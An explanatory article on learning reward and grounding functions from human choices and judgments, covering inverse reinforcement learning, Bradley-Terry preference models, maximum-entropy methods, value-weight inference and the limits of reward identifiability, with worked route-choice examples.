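# Learning reward and grounding functions from data, and how their errors distort inferred objectives

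## What is a grounding function, and what is inferred from it?

Reward learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system uses data to infer what people want, instead of following a goal written by a programmer. The data may be behaviour, such as the routes drivers take, or judgments, such as which of two answers a reader finds better. Such data rarely contain the things people care about in a usable form. For example, a road map stores segments and junctions, while a driver cares about time, fuel and perhaps safety. The system therefore needs a function that turns the raw description into the quantities that matter. A function that scores the same thing on several human values at once, such as efficiency and sustainability, is called a grounding function.

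A learner can infer from those scores how much a person cares about each value, and a machine often then acts on the result. A mistake in the scores can therefore make a driver seem to care more about the environment or about saving time than they do, and lead the car to take the wrong route.

### Rewards, policies and regret

Most work in the field describes behaviour as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of someone who makes a series of choices while the world changes, partly by chance. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) build the model from a set of states, a set of actions and three other parts. A transition rule p(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. A reward function R(s, a) assigns a number to each pair of state and action. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight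 of later rewards. On a road network, the state could be the stretch of road a car is on, and the action could be the turn it takes at the next junction.

A trajectory τ is a sequence of states and actions (s₀, a₀), (s₁, a₁), … Its return is the discounted sum of its rewards, R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + … A policy π gives the probability of taking each action in each state, and V(π) is its average return. The regret of π is V* − V(π), where V* is the average return of the best possible policy. Both terms use the true reward function, so a policy that scores highly under a mistaken reward function can still have a large regret.

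Inverse reinforcement learning searches for a reward function that would explain observed behaviour, whereas reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for a good policy. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) repeats the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument for inferring the reward function instead of copying the behaviour: even a slight change in the environment is likely to make a copied policy useless, whereas the reward function carries over. If a bridge closes, for example, a driver who dislikes hills will take a different road but will still dislike hills.

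Most learners compute the reward from features instead of assigning a separate number to every state and action. Features are measured properties φ₁(s, a), …, φₖ(s, a), such as the length of a road segment or its usual speed. In the simplest case, the reward is a weighted sum of them. Arora and Doshi describe an early success in which researchers inferred an expert helicopter pilot's preferences over 24 features from recorded flights, then used the resulting reward function to teach a remotely controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres.

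### Scores on several values

A feature is only a measurement. A score on a value is something more, because someone has to settle what the measurement is worth. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, begin with a list of m values that are at first nothing but names. For each value i they define an alignment function Aᵢ, which gives any option e a number, higher when e serves that value better. The grounding function is the list of these functions:

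G(e) = (A₁(e), …, Aₘ(e))

The option e can be a route, the outcome of a government policy or a whole trajectory. To get from scores to a preference, the researchers multiply each score by a weight and add:

w·G(e) = w₁A₁(e) + … + wₘAₘ(e)

Each person has their own weights. None is negative, so a person in this model can be indifferent to a value but cannot want less of it. Only the proportions matter, so weights of 2 and 1 produce the same preferences as 2/3 and 1/3.

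Sometimes a feature and a score are nearly the same. In the team's simulated road network, which has 714 segments and a layout from Shanghai, a segment's sustainability score is the negative of its fuel consumption. The features and scores differ more in their other test case, a fire in a high-rise building. The features there include the intensity of the fire, the number of people inside and the readiness of the equipment. The values are professionalism and "proximity", by which the researchers mean saving as many lives as possible regardless of the consequences. Evacuating the occupants scores high on proximity. Whether it is also professional depends on how fierce the fire is and how well the firefighter knows the building, and no instrument can measure professionalism directly.

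### Two routes

The same paper illustrates the arithmetic with a small example. A driver can choose between route 1, a short trip through a congested city centre, and route 2, a motorway trip that takes slightly longer but burns much less fuel. The scores are negative costs, so a score nearer zero is better. The driver gives efficiency a weight of 2 and sustainability a weight of 1. The last row of the table adds an error to the original example.

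| | Efficiency | Sustainability | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route 1 | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 |
| Route 2 | −2.1 | −1.2 | −5.4 |
| Route 2 with sustainability misread | −2.1 | −1.5 | −5.7 |

Route 2 wins by 0.2 because its large saving in fuel outweighs its small loss of time, even though the driver gives time more weight. But if the grounding function is slightly off and assigns route 2 a sustainability of −1.5, the route's total falls to −5.7, and a navigation system using that total sends the driver through the city centre. The regret of this mistaken choice is 0.2, the difference between the true totals.

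The misread score still ranks the routes correctly, since −1.5 is higher than −2.0, just as −1.2 was. A check of which route is more sustainable would therefore not reveal the error. But the weighted sum depends on the size of the gaps between scores as well as their direction. It also multiplies each error by the corresponding weight, so flipping this choice takes an error of more than 0.2 in route 2's sustainability, while an error of more than 0.1 in its efficiency is enough.

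Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues warn that the units matter too. Halving the unit of time doubles the efficiency scores, to −3.6 and −4.2. With weights of 2 and 1, route 1 then scores −9.2 and route 2 scores −9.6, so the preference reverses although neither the roads nor the driver has changed. Calling efficiency "twice as important" therefore means little until the scales are fixed.

The same arithmetic can be used to infer the weights from the choice. Suppose a learner does not know the weights and sees the driver take route 2. Let r be the weight on efficiency divided by the weight on sustainability. Route 2 gives up 0.3 of efficiency and gains 0.8 of sustainability, so the choice makes sense only if 0.3r is at most 0.8, which means r is at most about 2.7. The true ratio, 2, is within that range. With the misread score, the gain appears to be only 0.5, and the learner concludes that r is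 at most about 1.7. The learner's inference from the choice is valid, but it excludes the true ratio because the score is wrong.

### What a value means and how much it matters

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues divide the problem into two learning tasks. In value grounding learning, the learner works out what a value means in a particular domain from judgments about one value at a time, such as which of two trips is more sustainable and by how much. In value system identification, the learner works out how much weight a given person gives each value from that person's choices among whole options, where all the values matter at once. The two tasks can be quite independent. For example, a team could take its grounding from a questionnaire and learn only the weights from behaviour.

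The split rests on the assumption that people share a grounding and differ in their weights. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, defend this assumption by citing medicine, where they see near-consensus on what the values mean, and the World Values Survey, where people from different countries diverge in their value-based opinions. The assumption will not hold everywhere. Fairness can mean a balance of give and take to one person and an equal division of the workload to another. If two colleagues choose differently for that reason, a learner with a single fairness score can represent the difference only in the weights, so it will infer that one of them cares less about fairness.

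For behaviour that unfolds over time, the researchers add some structure. They assume that a trajectory's score on a value is the sum of the scores of its steps, and that a person's overall preference is a weighted sum across values. Since both operations are sums, the order does not matter, and one can apply the weights at each step and then add along the trajectory. Writing Rᵢ(s, a) for the score of a single step on value i, this gives

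R(s, a) = w₁R₁(s, a) + … + wₘRₘ(s, a)

which is an ordinary reward function, ready for any standard method of finding a policy. They also need a behavioural model, meaning an assumption about how choices follow from wants. Theirs is that people pick the trajectories that come out best by their own weights. The whole chain is then:

judgments about each value → grounding function → weights, inferred with the help of observed choices → combined reward function → policy

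Nothing further down the chain corrects the grounding. The learner fits the weights to whatever scores it has.

### Where the ideas come from

Economists were inferring preferences from choices well before machine learning researchers were. Rawat and Rust trace the economists' methods to McFadden's 1973 work on single choices and Rust's 1987 extension of it to sequences of choices. In machine learning, *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) dates the inverse problem to a 1998 paper by Russell. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, then characterised all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal and derived three algorithms for extracting one. The largest published application Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where engineers fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million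 trips. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) reports that this improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent.

Inverse reinforcement learning requires someone who can demonstrate the task. Hardly anyone can show a many-jointed, non-human robot how to move, but most people can tell a good attempt from a bad one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, therefore showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips and fitted a reward function to their judgments of which was better. Others had already learned from comparisons, but on much simpler tasks. With this method, about an hour of human feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. The reward function maps observations and actions directly to a single number, with no separate grounding and weights. When it is wrong, we can't tell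 whether the error is in the grounding of what people mean or in the weight given to what they care about.

The practice of keeping those two apart comes more from research on human values. *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* (Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues, 2023) divides the work into identifying which values are relevant in a context, estimating how each person ranks them, and aggregating the rankings into a social consensus. It describes the influence of the first step on the other two as "largely unexplored". Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, in their paper on societies, point out that this scheme has no step for grounding. Without one, a learner may know that sustainability is relevant and be ready to estimate its weight, but have no way to score a route on it. An earlier paper, *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues,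 2025), supplied that step for one-off choices. It used data on real decisions between train journeys to learn one shared grounding together with a set of weights for each group of travellers.

### Three places to look for an error

In a simulation, where the truth is known, a researcher can measure the error in the learned function, the error in the inferred weights, or the regret of the policy. An error can be large by one of these measures and small by another.

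The most direct check is to compare the learned function with the true one, but Arora and Doshi think this works poorly for reward functions. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding a constant to all of them, leaves the best policy unchanged, so two functions can have very different values and still be equivalent in use. Two functions that differ at only a few states can also produce quite different behaviour. Counting the states where two policies disagree is not much better, since one wrong action in a crucial state barely changes the count. Arora and Doshi settle on measuring how much true return is lost by following the learned policy instead of the expert's, which equals the regret if the expert is optimal. Computing this loss requires the true reward function, so the measure is useful for testing methods but of little help with a system already in use.

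The inferred weights can be wrong even when the grounding is accurate and the weights produce the right routes. One simulated driver in the Shanghai network had weights of 0, 0.33 and 0.67 on sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The algorithm of Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues inferred 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45 from an almost perfect grounding. Those weights led to the same routes, apart from ties. Fast roads in this network also save fuel, so drivers who care about speed and drivers who care about fuel choose much the same routes.

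An engineer who only wants good routes may not mind if the inferred reward is wrong. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) showed that a learner can perform nearly as well as an expert without recovering the expert's reward function. The error usually matters to economists, because they infer preferences to predict what people will do in new conditions. Rawat and Rust cite a study of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The study inferred consumers' preferences under that tax and used them to compute what would happen if the government lowered it and taxed fuel more. A wrong weight can spoil that kind of prediction even if it fits all past behaviour. The simulated driver gives no weight to fuel, but the inferred weight of 0.15 does no harm as long as the fast roads also use little fuel. If a fast road that burns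 a lot of fuel opens, the learned policy may steer the driver away from it.

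## How are reward and grounding functions learned from data?

There is a standard procedure for learning from people's judgments and another for learning from their behaviour. Both assume that people are more likely to choose better options but don't always choose the best one. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues learn the grounding function from judgments and each person's weights from behaviour.

### From comparisons to scores

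In preference learning, the learner sees which of two trajectories a person preferred but never sees a score, so it needs a formula for how scores turn into choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) places it among models of choice that go back to Thurstone's work of 1927, and notes that the standard way of fitting language models to human preferences still begins with a reward model learned from such pairs. If R(τ) is the total reward of a trajectory, the probability that a person prefers τ to τ′ is

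P(τ ≻ τ′) = exp R(τ) / (exp R(τ) + exp R(τ′)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[R(τ) − R(τ′)]))

The model's prediction depends only on the difference between the two totals. Christiano and colleagues compare it to the Elo system in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other. A difference of 0 gives each option an even chance of being preferred, while a difference of 1 gives the option with the higher total a 73 percent chance and a difference of 3 gives it 95 percent. In the earlier example, the city and motorway routes had weighted totals of −5.6 and −5.4, so the model gives the motorway a 55 percent chance. On sustainability alone the difference was 0.8, which gives 69 percent.

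The learner runs this formula backwards. It starts with an arbitrary reward function, predicts each judgment from it, and measures how bad the predictions are with the cross-entropy loss. For a pair in which the learner gives τ the probability p, the loss is

−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

where the label y is 1 if the person chose τ and 0 if they chose τ′. Suppose the current function gives two video clips totals of 1 and 0, so that the first should win with probability 0.73, and the person picks the second. The loss is 1.31. One step of gradient descent lowers the first total and raises the second, each in proportion to the error in the prediction, 0.73. With a step size of 0.5, the totals become 0.63 and 0.37. The predicted chance of the first clip falls to 0.57 and the loss to 0.84. Had the person picked the first clip, the error would have been only 0.27, and the same step would have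 pushed the totals a little further apart.

The learner adjusts the totals indirectly, by changing the parameters of a function, usually a neural network, that assigns a reward to every moment of every clip. Each correction therefore also changes the scores of other clips that look similar. As a result, a few hundred or a few thousand judgments can produce scores for situations nobody judged, but a single mistaken judgment also affects more than one clip.

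Christiano and colleagues adapted the basic method to human judgments. They set y to 0.5 when someone called two clips equally good and dropped the pair when someone could not compare them. They also assumed that people answer at random 10 percent of the time. If two clips' scores differ by 5, the original formula gives a person less than a 1 percent chance of choosing the worse clip. Allowing for random answers raises that chance to about 6 percent, so a single mistaken answer no longer causes a large change in the scores. They trained several reward functions on resampled data and showed people the pairs on which these functions disagreed most, although in some tasks this made the results worse.

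The formula assumes that one score per option can account for all the judgments. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives an exact test of that assumption using the log odds of each choice, log(P/(1 − P)). Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log odds equal the difference in scores, so around any cycle, from A to B to C and back to A, they must sum to zero. If people choose A over B 73 percent of the time and B over C 73 percent of the time, they must choose A over C 88 percent of the time. If they choose A over C only 60 percent of the time, no set of scores fits. The fitting procedure still returns scores, which can reverse the ranking people would reach by careful thought. According to the paper, judgments will generally fail the test when people's attention varies from one comparison to another. Passing does not prove much, because a steady liking for concise answers or familiar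 formats behaves exactly like part of a score and so passes too.

### From behaviour to weights

A recorded trip is not a choice between two options. The driver picked one path out of an enormous number. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extended the exponential formula to this case. When every action has a certain outcome, as on a road network, the probability of a whole path is

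P(τ) = exp(w·f(τ)) / Z

where f(τ) is the sum of the features along the path, w is the list of weights, and Z is the sum of exp(w·f) over all possible paths. For any two paths, the odds are the same as in the Bradley-Terry model. The name refers to the derivation. Many probability distributions over paths would reproduce the average features of the demonstrated trips, and Ziebart and colleagues take the one with the greatest entropy, which is the one that favours no path over another beyond what those averages require.

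The learner then looks for weights under which the demonstrated trips are as probable as possible. Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out the search as a loop:

1. Guess the weights and compute the reward R(s, a) of every state and action.
2. Compute a "soft-optimal" policy, working backwards from the destination. The value of an action, Q(s, a), is its immediate reward plus the average value of the states it leads to. The value of a state is V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s, a), and the policy takes action a with probability exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)). Better actions are more likely, but no action is ruled out.
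3. Run this policy forwards from the starting point and work out how often, on average, it visits each state.
4. Subtract these visits from the visits in the demonstrations. Raise the weight of any feature that the demonstrations contain more of, lower the weight of any feature they contain less of, and go back to step 2 with the new weights.

The loop stops when the two sets of visits agree.

For example, a learner can estimate the weights a driver gives to efficiency and sustainability when the driver takes the motorway on 8 trips out of 10. With both weights starting at 1, the motorway totals −3.3 and the other route −3.8, so the learner's policy takes the motorway on 62 percent of trips. Compared with the policy, the driver's trips average 0.05 less efficiency and 0.14 more sustainability. Adding these differences to the weights gives 0.95 and 1.14, which raises the policy's share of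 motorway trips to 65 percent. Repeating the step brings the share to 80 percent, at weights of about 0.64 and 1.97. A learner that starts from 2 and 1 instead ends at about 1.51 and 2.30. Both results fit the trips equally well because one pair of routes gives only one equation for the two weights.

The size of the weights matters as well as their ratio, because it reflects how consistently someone chooses. Doubling both weights, 0.64 and 1.97, does not change the driver's priorities but raises the predicted share of motorway trips from 80 to 94 percent.

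The logarithm of a sum in step 2 affects the probability the model gives each path. Suppose three paths are equally good and two of them share a first turn. The maximum-entropy model gives each path a probability of one third. Some earlier methods instead gave each action the value of the best path that follows it. Under that rule, the driver is equally likely to take either first turn, so the path with its own first turn gets a probability of one half and the other two get a quarter each. A learner using this rule could mistake an effect of the road layout for the driver's preference.

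Ziebart and colleagues tested their method on GPS data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, which yielded about 13,000 trips over a network of more than 300,000 road segments. They described each path by 22 counts, such as the miles of each type of road and the number of hard left turns. On 7,403 trips held back from training, the predicted route shared 78.8 percent of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72.4 percent when the fastest route was used as the prediction.

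The original method only approximates the effect of chance, by assuming that random outcomes have little effect on how people behave. Ziebart's later version, maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, deals with this problem, which *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) calls one of the original method's main theoretical drawbacks. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) describes the later version as the most popular formulation in the field. Wulfmeier and colleagues removed a different restriction by replacing the weighted sum of features with a neural network, trained using the differences in visits from step 4 as the error signal. Each round still solves the whole decision problem again, and Arora and Doshi point out that this takes most of the computing time.

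### Why the grounding needs graded comparisons

A team could also try to learn a grounding function from behaviour, for example by watching someone who cares only about sustainability. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues do not, because many reward functions can fit the same behaviour. Suppose a person in a single state with three actions, a, b and c, always chooses a. Any reward function that ranks a highest fits this behaviour, however it ranks b and c. The maximum-entropy loop does not reveal how the person ranks b and c. If each action has its own free score and all the scores start equal, the loop lowers the scores of b and c by the same amount in every round, so they end up tied only because they started tied.

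A learner can rank b and c even if nobody chose either, provided they share features with options that people did choose between. If b and c are roads, and the learner has worked out from other choices how much a litre of fuel matters, it can compare them by how much fuel each uses. The accuracy of that ranking depends on how well the features capture what people care about.

Comparisons provide information about unchosen options, since one can ask whether b is more sustainable than c. But a yes-or-no answer doesn't show how much more sustainable b is, which the weighted sum requires. In their paper on societies, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues define a grounding as an order over trajectories for each value, and many numerical functions represent the same order. The misread sustainability score, for example, kept the two routes in the same order but still reversed the recommendation.

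In principle, repeated yes-or-no questions could recover the size of the gap between two answers, because the Bradley-Terry model ties it to how often people choose each one. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) objects that real datasets typically compare any two answers only once, which is not enough to estimate a frequency. It also argues that a frequency need not measure importance. If nearly everyone prefers a correct diagnosis to a wrong one, and nearly everyone prefers a tidy paragraph to a messy one, the model treats the two improvements as equally large. Still, *ResponseRank* (2025) found that standard Bradley-Terry learners pick up some strength of preference from yes-or-no judgments, though a method using direct signals of strength, such as how quickly people respond, consistently captured it better.

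Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues ask for the strength outright. For each value i, their dataset contains pairs of trajectories with a label between 0 and 1:

y = exp Aᵢ(τ) / (exp Aᵢ(τ) + exp Aᵢ(τ′))

This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, but y is now a measurement rather than the probability of a choice. A label of 0.5 means the two trajectories serve the value equally well, and a label near 1 means τ serves it far better. The gap in scores is log(y/(1 − y)). For the two routes, the true label on sustainability is 0.69, while the misread score would imply 0.62. A graded label can therefore expose an error that a yes-or-no answer would miss.

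Few people can produce such numbers unaided. The team suggests asking them to rate each trajectory on a scale, say from 1 to 5, and using the ratings in place of the scores in the formula. This treats one point on the scale as equal to one unit of score, which is a convention that nobody has checked by measurement.

### The two stages

Stage one handles each value separately. The learner takes a batch of labelled pairs for, say, sustainability, predicts each label from its current reward function, computes the cross-entropy loss and adjusts the parameters to reduce it. After many such steps it has a function Rᵢ(s, a) for sustainability, and it starts again with the next value. (Anyone copying the published pseudocode should note that its update line omits the minus sign of the loss and, taken literally, would make the fit worse.)

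Stage two freezes these functions and turns to one person at a time. The learner needs only that person's trajectories. It guesses a weight for each value, adds up the weighted rewards, computes the soft-optimal policy and compares visits, as in the loop above, except that it counts visits to each pair of state and action. Each weight then changes by

Δwᵢ = λ Σ [μ(s, a) − μ̂(s, a)] Rᵢ(s, a)

where μ counts the person's visits, μ̂ counts the policy's, λ is the step size and the sum runs over all states and actions. If the person passes through sustainable road segments more often than the policy does, the weight on sustainability goes up.

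This division suits the data a team is likely to have. Expert judgments are scarce, but stage one needs only one set of them for everyone. The researchers conjecture that behaviour is easier to collect, and stage two fits only a few numbers per person. Their experiments had no shortage of either kind of data. They computed the labels from the true scores and took the visit counts in stage two from each simulated agent's exact policy instead of from a sample of trips. They have tried a related method on real decisions about train journeys, where yes-or-no preferences were enough, but not yet on real behaviour that unfolds over time.

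### What the propositions guarantee

The team proves three propositions about stage one. The first is that the learned total of each compared trajectory equals its true total plus the same constant. This assumes that the labels come exactly from the true scores, that the learner's function can represent the true reward function, that training reaches the lowest possible loss, and that a chain of comparisons connects all the trajectories. The loss for a pair is lowest when the predicted probability equals the label, which fixes the gap between the two totals. With a chain, the gap between A and B and the gap between B and C determine the gap between A and C. If someone compares city routes only with other city routes, and country routes only with other country routes, the labels don't determine the gap between the two groups.

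The researchers note that this guarantee covers only the trajectories in the dataset. A flexible network can match every label and still give a new route an absurd score. Even for the compared routes, the proposition fixes only the totals, not how much fuel each stretch of road used. A policy that combines familiar stretches in a new order depends on those individual amounts.

Their second proposition shows why the leftover constant does no harm. If the learned scores equal the true ones up to a separate constant for each value and one positive factor shared by all values, then any set of weights produces the same preferences with either set of scores. The ratings could break the requirement that the factor be shared. If people spread their comfort ratings over the whole scale and bunch their sustainability ratings in the middle, the learned scores stretch comfort relative to sustainability,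 and the weights inferred in stage two will shift to compensate.

The third proposition does cover unseen trajectories, but it requires a strong assumption. If the true reward is a weighted sum of p features, and the learner uses a function of the same form, then comparisons among p + 1 trajectories recover the reward exactly for every state and action, provided the trajectories differ from one another in p independent ways. The differences between their p + 1 totals then give p independent equations, enough to solve for the p unknown coefficients. With time and fuel as the features, three routes are enough unless their time and fuel values lie on a line. For example, if the second route takes one minute and one litre more than the first, and the third takes two minutes and two litres more than the first, the comparisons reveal only the sum of the two coefficients.

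Four trips would therefore be enough for the simulated road network, which has three features and scores that are linear in them. The team used 7,000 comparisons because in practice nobody knows in advance whether the reward is linear or which trips to compare. They used 10,000 in the firefighting case, where the third proposition does not apply because the scores follow conditional rules that no weighted sum of the separate measurements can reproduce. For example, evacuating an area that is already empty scores −1 on both values.

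### Learning the features too

Both stages take the features as given, so neither can learn that a driver avoids traffic noise if nobody measured it. Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021), in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, learn a missing feature from the comparisons. Their reward function for a simulated car is a weighted sum of four hand-written features (staying in lane, keeping speed, heading and avoiding collisions) and a fifth that a small neural network computes. They train the network and the weights together on the same yes-or-no answers.

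The usual method for choosing questions picks the pair whose comparison should give the learner the most information. In one case, it asked people to choose between a car that repeatedly crashed into another and a car that left the road and drove backwards. Katz and colleagues instead showed pairs in which each car drove as well as possible under some plausible set of reward weights.

Fifteen licensed drivers each answered 100 such questions, and the researchers tested the fitted functions on 75 more. The extra feature improved predictions by 2 to 21 percent for all but one driver. The hand-written features already predicted that driver's answers better than anyone else's, which may have left little for the extra feature to explain.

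The learned feature improved predictions but made the weights harder to interpret. For one driver, it peaked when the car pointed straight down the road, which the hand-written heading feature already measured. The weight on the heading feature therefore no longer shows how much this driver cares about heading, because the network captures part of that preference. This cannot happen in the two-stage method, because a person's behaviour cannot change or correct the learned meaning of sustainability. Joint learning can use choices to correct a feature, but it has no judgments about individual values to show whether it has corrected the feature or only made it fit the choices.

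Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, learn more from each comparison by asking people for reasons. In a mushroom-picking task, they ask which of two mushrooms is better, which has the better colour, smell, shape and so on, and which of these features mattered. The loss is a weighted average of two Bradley-Terry losses, one for whole mushrooms and one for single features, and equal weighting worked best. They also treat any feature that a person did not mention as irrelevant to that choice. If someone prefers a light brown mushroom to a heavy green one because of its colour, the learner adds an invented pair in which a heavy brown mushroom is preferred to a light green one.

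With simulated answers, this combination learned an accurate reward function from fewer comparisons than whole-mushroom judgments alone, most clearly when only one of the six features mattered. It also did better on a flight-booking task, where GPT-4 turned people's written descriptions of what they wanted into lists of relevant features. A study with 36 people gave similar results to the simulations, but the researchers had given these people a reward function and taught them to calculate scores from it. The study therefore shows that people can communicate written preferences they have been given, which is easier than working out their own.

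The method also needs features that people can judge and a learner can swap one at a time. Peng and colleagues note that this may be hard with text, because it is difficult to swap the toxicity of two answers without changing anything else. Sometimes a preference does not break down into features. A person may prefer a football to a basketball without caring about size, colour or bounce, in which case questions about those features would teach the learner nothing about the choice.

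## What can perfect data not settle?

As in the earlier example, someone who always picks the best of three actions never reveals how they rank the other two. Watching the same choice a million times does not help, because there are no errors to average out. A reward function is identifiable if unlimited, error-free data would single it out. This person's reward function is not identifiable, because many functions fit their choices equally well. A learner can therefore use the data correctly and still rank the two unchosen actions wrongly.

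The gap in the learner's knowledge may never cause trouble, because a policy based on any reward function that fits the data will take the best action while it is available. If that action disappears, the policy has to choose between the other two, and the data don't show which is better. Larger problems have the same gap. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that in anything bigger than a single state with two actions, some reward functions share all their best policies but rank the remaining policies differently.

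### Changes that leave the ranking of policies alone

Some changes to a reward function do not even affect the ranking of inferior policies. There are three of them, and they are easiest to write down if the reward may also depend on the next state, s′. Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number c:

R₂(s, a, s′) = c · R₁(s, a, s′)

Potential shaping gives each state s an arbitrary number Φ(s), its potential, and adds the discounted change in potential to every step:

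R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose a traveller is in one of two places, A or B, and either stays or moves at each step. The discount factor γ is 0.9, and the potentials are 0 for A and 100 for B.

| | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 1 | 1 |
| Move from A to B | 0 | 90 |
| Stay in B | 2 | −8 |
| Move from B to A | 0 | −100 |

A traveller who starts in A gets a return of 10 from staying and 18 from moving to B and remaining there, with either column of rewards, even though the shaped rewards look like those of someone who enjoys travelling to B and hates being there. Shaping adds 90 to the reward for moving to B and subtracts 10 for every step spent there. With a discount factor of 0.9, those subtractions total exactly 90 when discounted to the time of the move. Along any endless trajectory, the added terms cancel except for the potential of the starting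 state, which is the same for every policy. Adding a constant to all rewards is the special case in which every state has the same potential.

Redistribution over next states changes the rewards for the possible outcomes of an action but keeps their average:

Σ p(s′ | s, a) R₂(s, a, s′) = Σ p(s′ | s, a) R₁(s, a, s′)

where the sums run over next states. If a road is clear half the time and jammed half the time, a reward of 1 in both cases is equivalent to 101 when it is clear and −99 when it is jammed. Transitions that never happen can have any reward at all.

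Skalse and Abate prove that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when some combination of scaling, shaping and redistribution turns one into the other.

### What each kind of data leaves open

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out how much various kinds of data leave undetermined about the reward function. They assume unlimited data and a learner that correctly models how people choose. "Noisy" here means that people choose according to the exponential formulas of the previous section, picking better options more often but not always.

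| Data | What stays undetermined | Enough to find a best policy in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of short stretches of behaviour | Rewards for impossible transitions | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Rewards for unreachable transitions; shaping with equal potentials at all starting states | Yes |
| Actions of a noisy chooser | Shaping and redistribution | Yes |
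| Actions of a perfect chooser | Any change that keeps the same actions best in each state | Yes |
| Error-free comparisons of short stretches | At least the scale, and in some environments much more | Not always |

A judge who never makes a mistake reveals less than one who sometimes does. If a noisy judge picks one trip over another 73 percent of the time, we can infer that the gap between their scores is 1. A perfect judge picks the better trip every time, whether the gap is 1 or 100. The size of the gap matters when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose three outcomes have rewards of 1, 2 and 10. A 50-50 chance of the worst or the best is worth 5.5 on average, which is better than a certain 2. If the best outcome is worth only 2.5, the average falls to 1.75 and the certain 2 is better, even though the order of the three outcomes hasn't changed.

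The advantage of noisy data depends on the noise having exactly the assumed form, and on repeating each comparison enough times to measure how often each option is chosen.

The actions of a perfect chooser leave the reward function most ambiguous. To build another reward function that fits them, one can give every state an arbitrary new value, then set the rewards so that the observed actions achieve those values and all other actions fall short by any amount. The new reward function can still be used to compute a best policy, provided the environment doesn't change.

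### When the environment changes

Russell argued for inferring rewards instead of copying behaviour because rewards carry over to new conditions. The true reward function does, but an equivalent one may not. In the example of A and B, suppose the learner inferred the shaped rewards, and an engineer then computes a policy with a discount factor of 0.91 instead of 0.90. The repayments on the loan are now worth 101, more than the 90 paid out, so the computed policy stays in A. Its true return is 11.1, while moving to B would have earned 20.2.

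A change in the transition rule can cause similar errors. If the chance of a jam rises from 50 to 60 percent, the road with a reward of 1 in either case is still worth 1, but the rewards of 101 without a jam and −99 with one, which also averaged 1 before, now average −19. The road from A to B might also close, so that anyone who tries to take it ends up back in A. If the learned function gives the reward of 90 for trying the road instead of for arriving at B, the best policy under that function is to keep trying the closed road forever.

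Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues prove a general version. For any reward function and any change in the transition rule, one can choose any average rewards for the states and actions the change affects. Some reward function will have those averages under the new rule and be equivalent to the original under the old one. Skalse and Abate add that this holds however small the change is, and they prove a similar result for the discount factor whenever actions affect which state comes next.

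These results describe the worst case. A sensible learner would not choose a potential of 100, and in practice its design determines which of the equivalent functions it selects. Some designs rule out much of the ambiguity. If the reward depends only on the state and action, as in the model of Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, redistribution is no longer possible. If the reward must also be a weighted sum of fuel and time, most forms of shaping are impossible too, because a potential for each junction generally can't be written as such a sum. The inferred reward may then carry over well, but only if the designer was right about what drivers care about. Data from several environments can also help, as Skalse and Abate note, citing Cao and colleagues, because a function that imitates the true one on one road network may not do so on another.

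### Weights and their units

A grounding function adds another ambiguity because each value has its own scale. The ratio of two weights is the rate at which someone would trade one value for the other. The driver in the earlier example has a sustainability-to-efficiency ratio of 0.5, and so would give up half a unit of efficiency for one unit of sustainability. Choosing route 2, which loses 0.3 units of efficiency and gains 0.8 units of sustainability, implies a ratio of at least 0.375.

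Suppose the learned grounding halves all the sustainability scores. It still ranks every pair of routes correctly on each value. But the gain now appears to be 0.4, so the same choice implies a ratio of at least 0.75, which excludes 0.5.

Halving the scores only changes the unit. In the new unit the driver's true ratio is 1, which is above 0.75, and a learner that uses the halved scores to infer both the weights and the policy will recommend the right route. The recommendation can go wrong when someone applies weights from one set of units to scores in another. If a survey establishes weights of 2 and 1 on the original scales and an engineer applies them to the halved scores, route 1 totals −4.6 and route 2 totals −4.8, so the navigation system sends the driver through the city centre.

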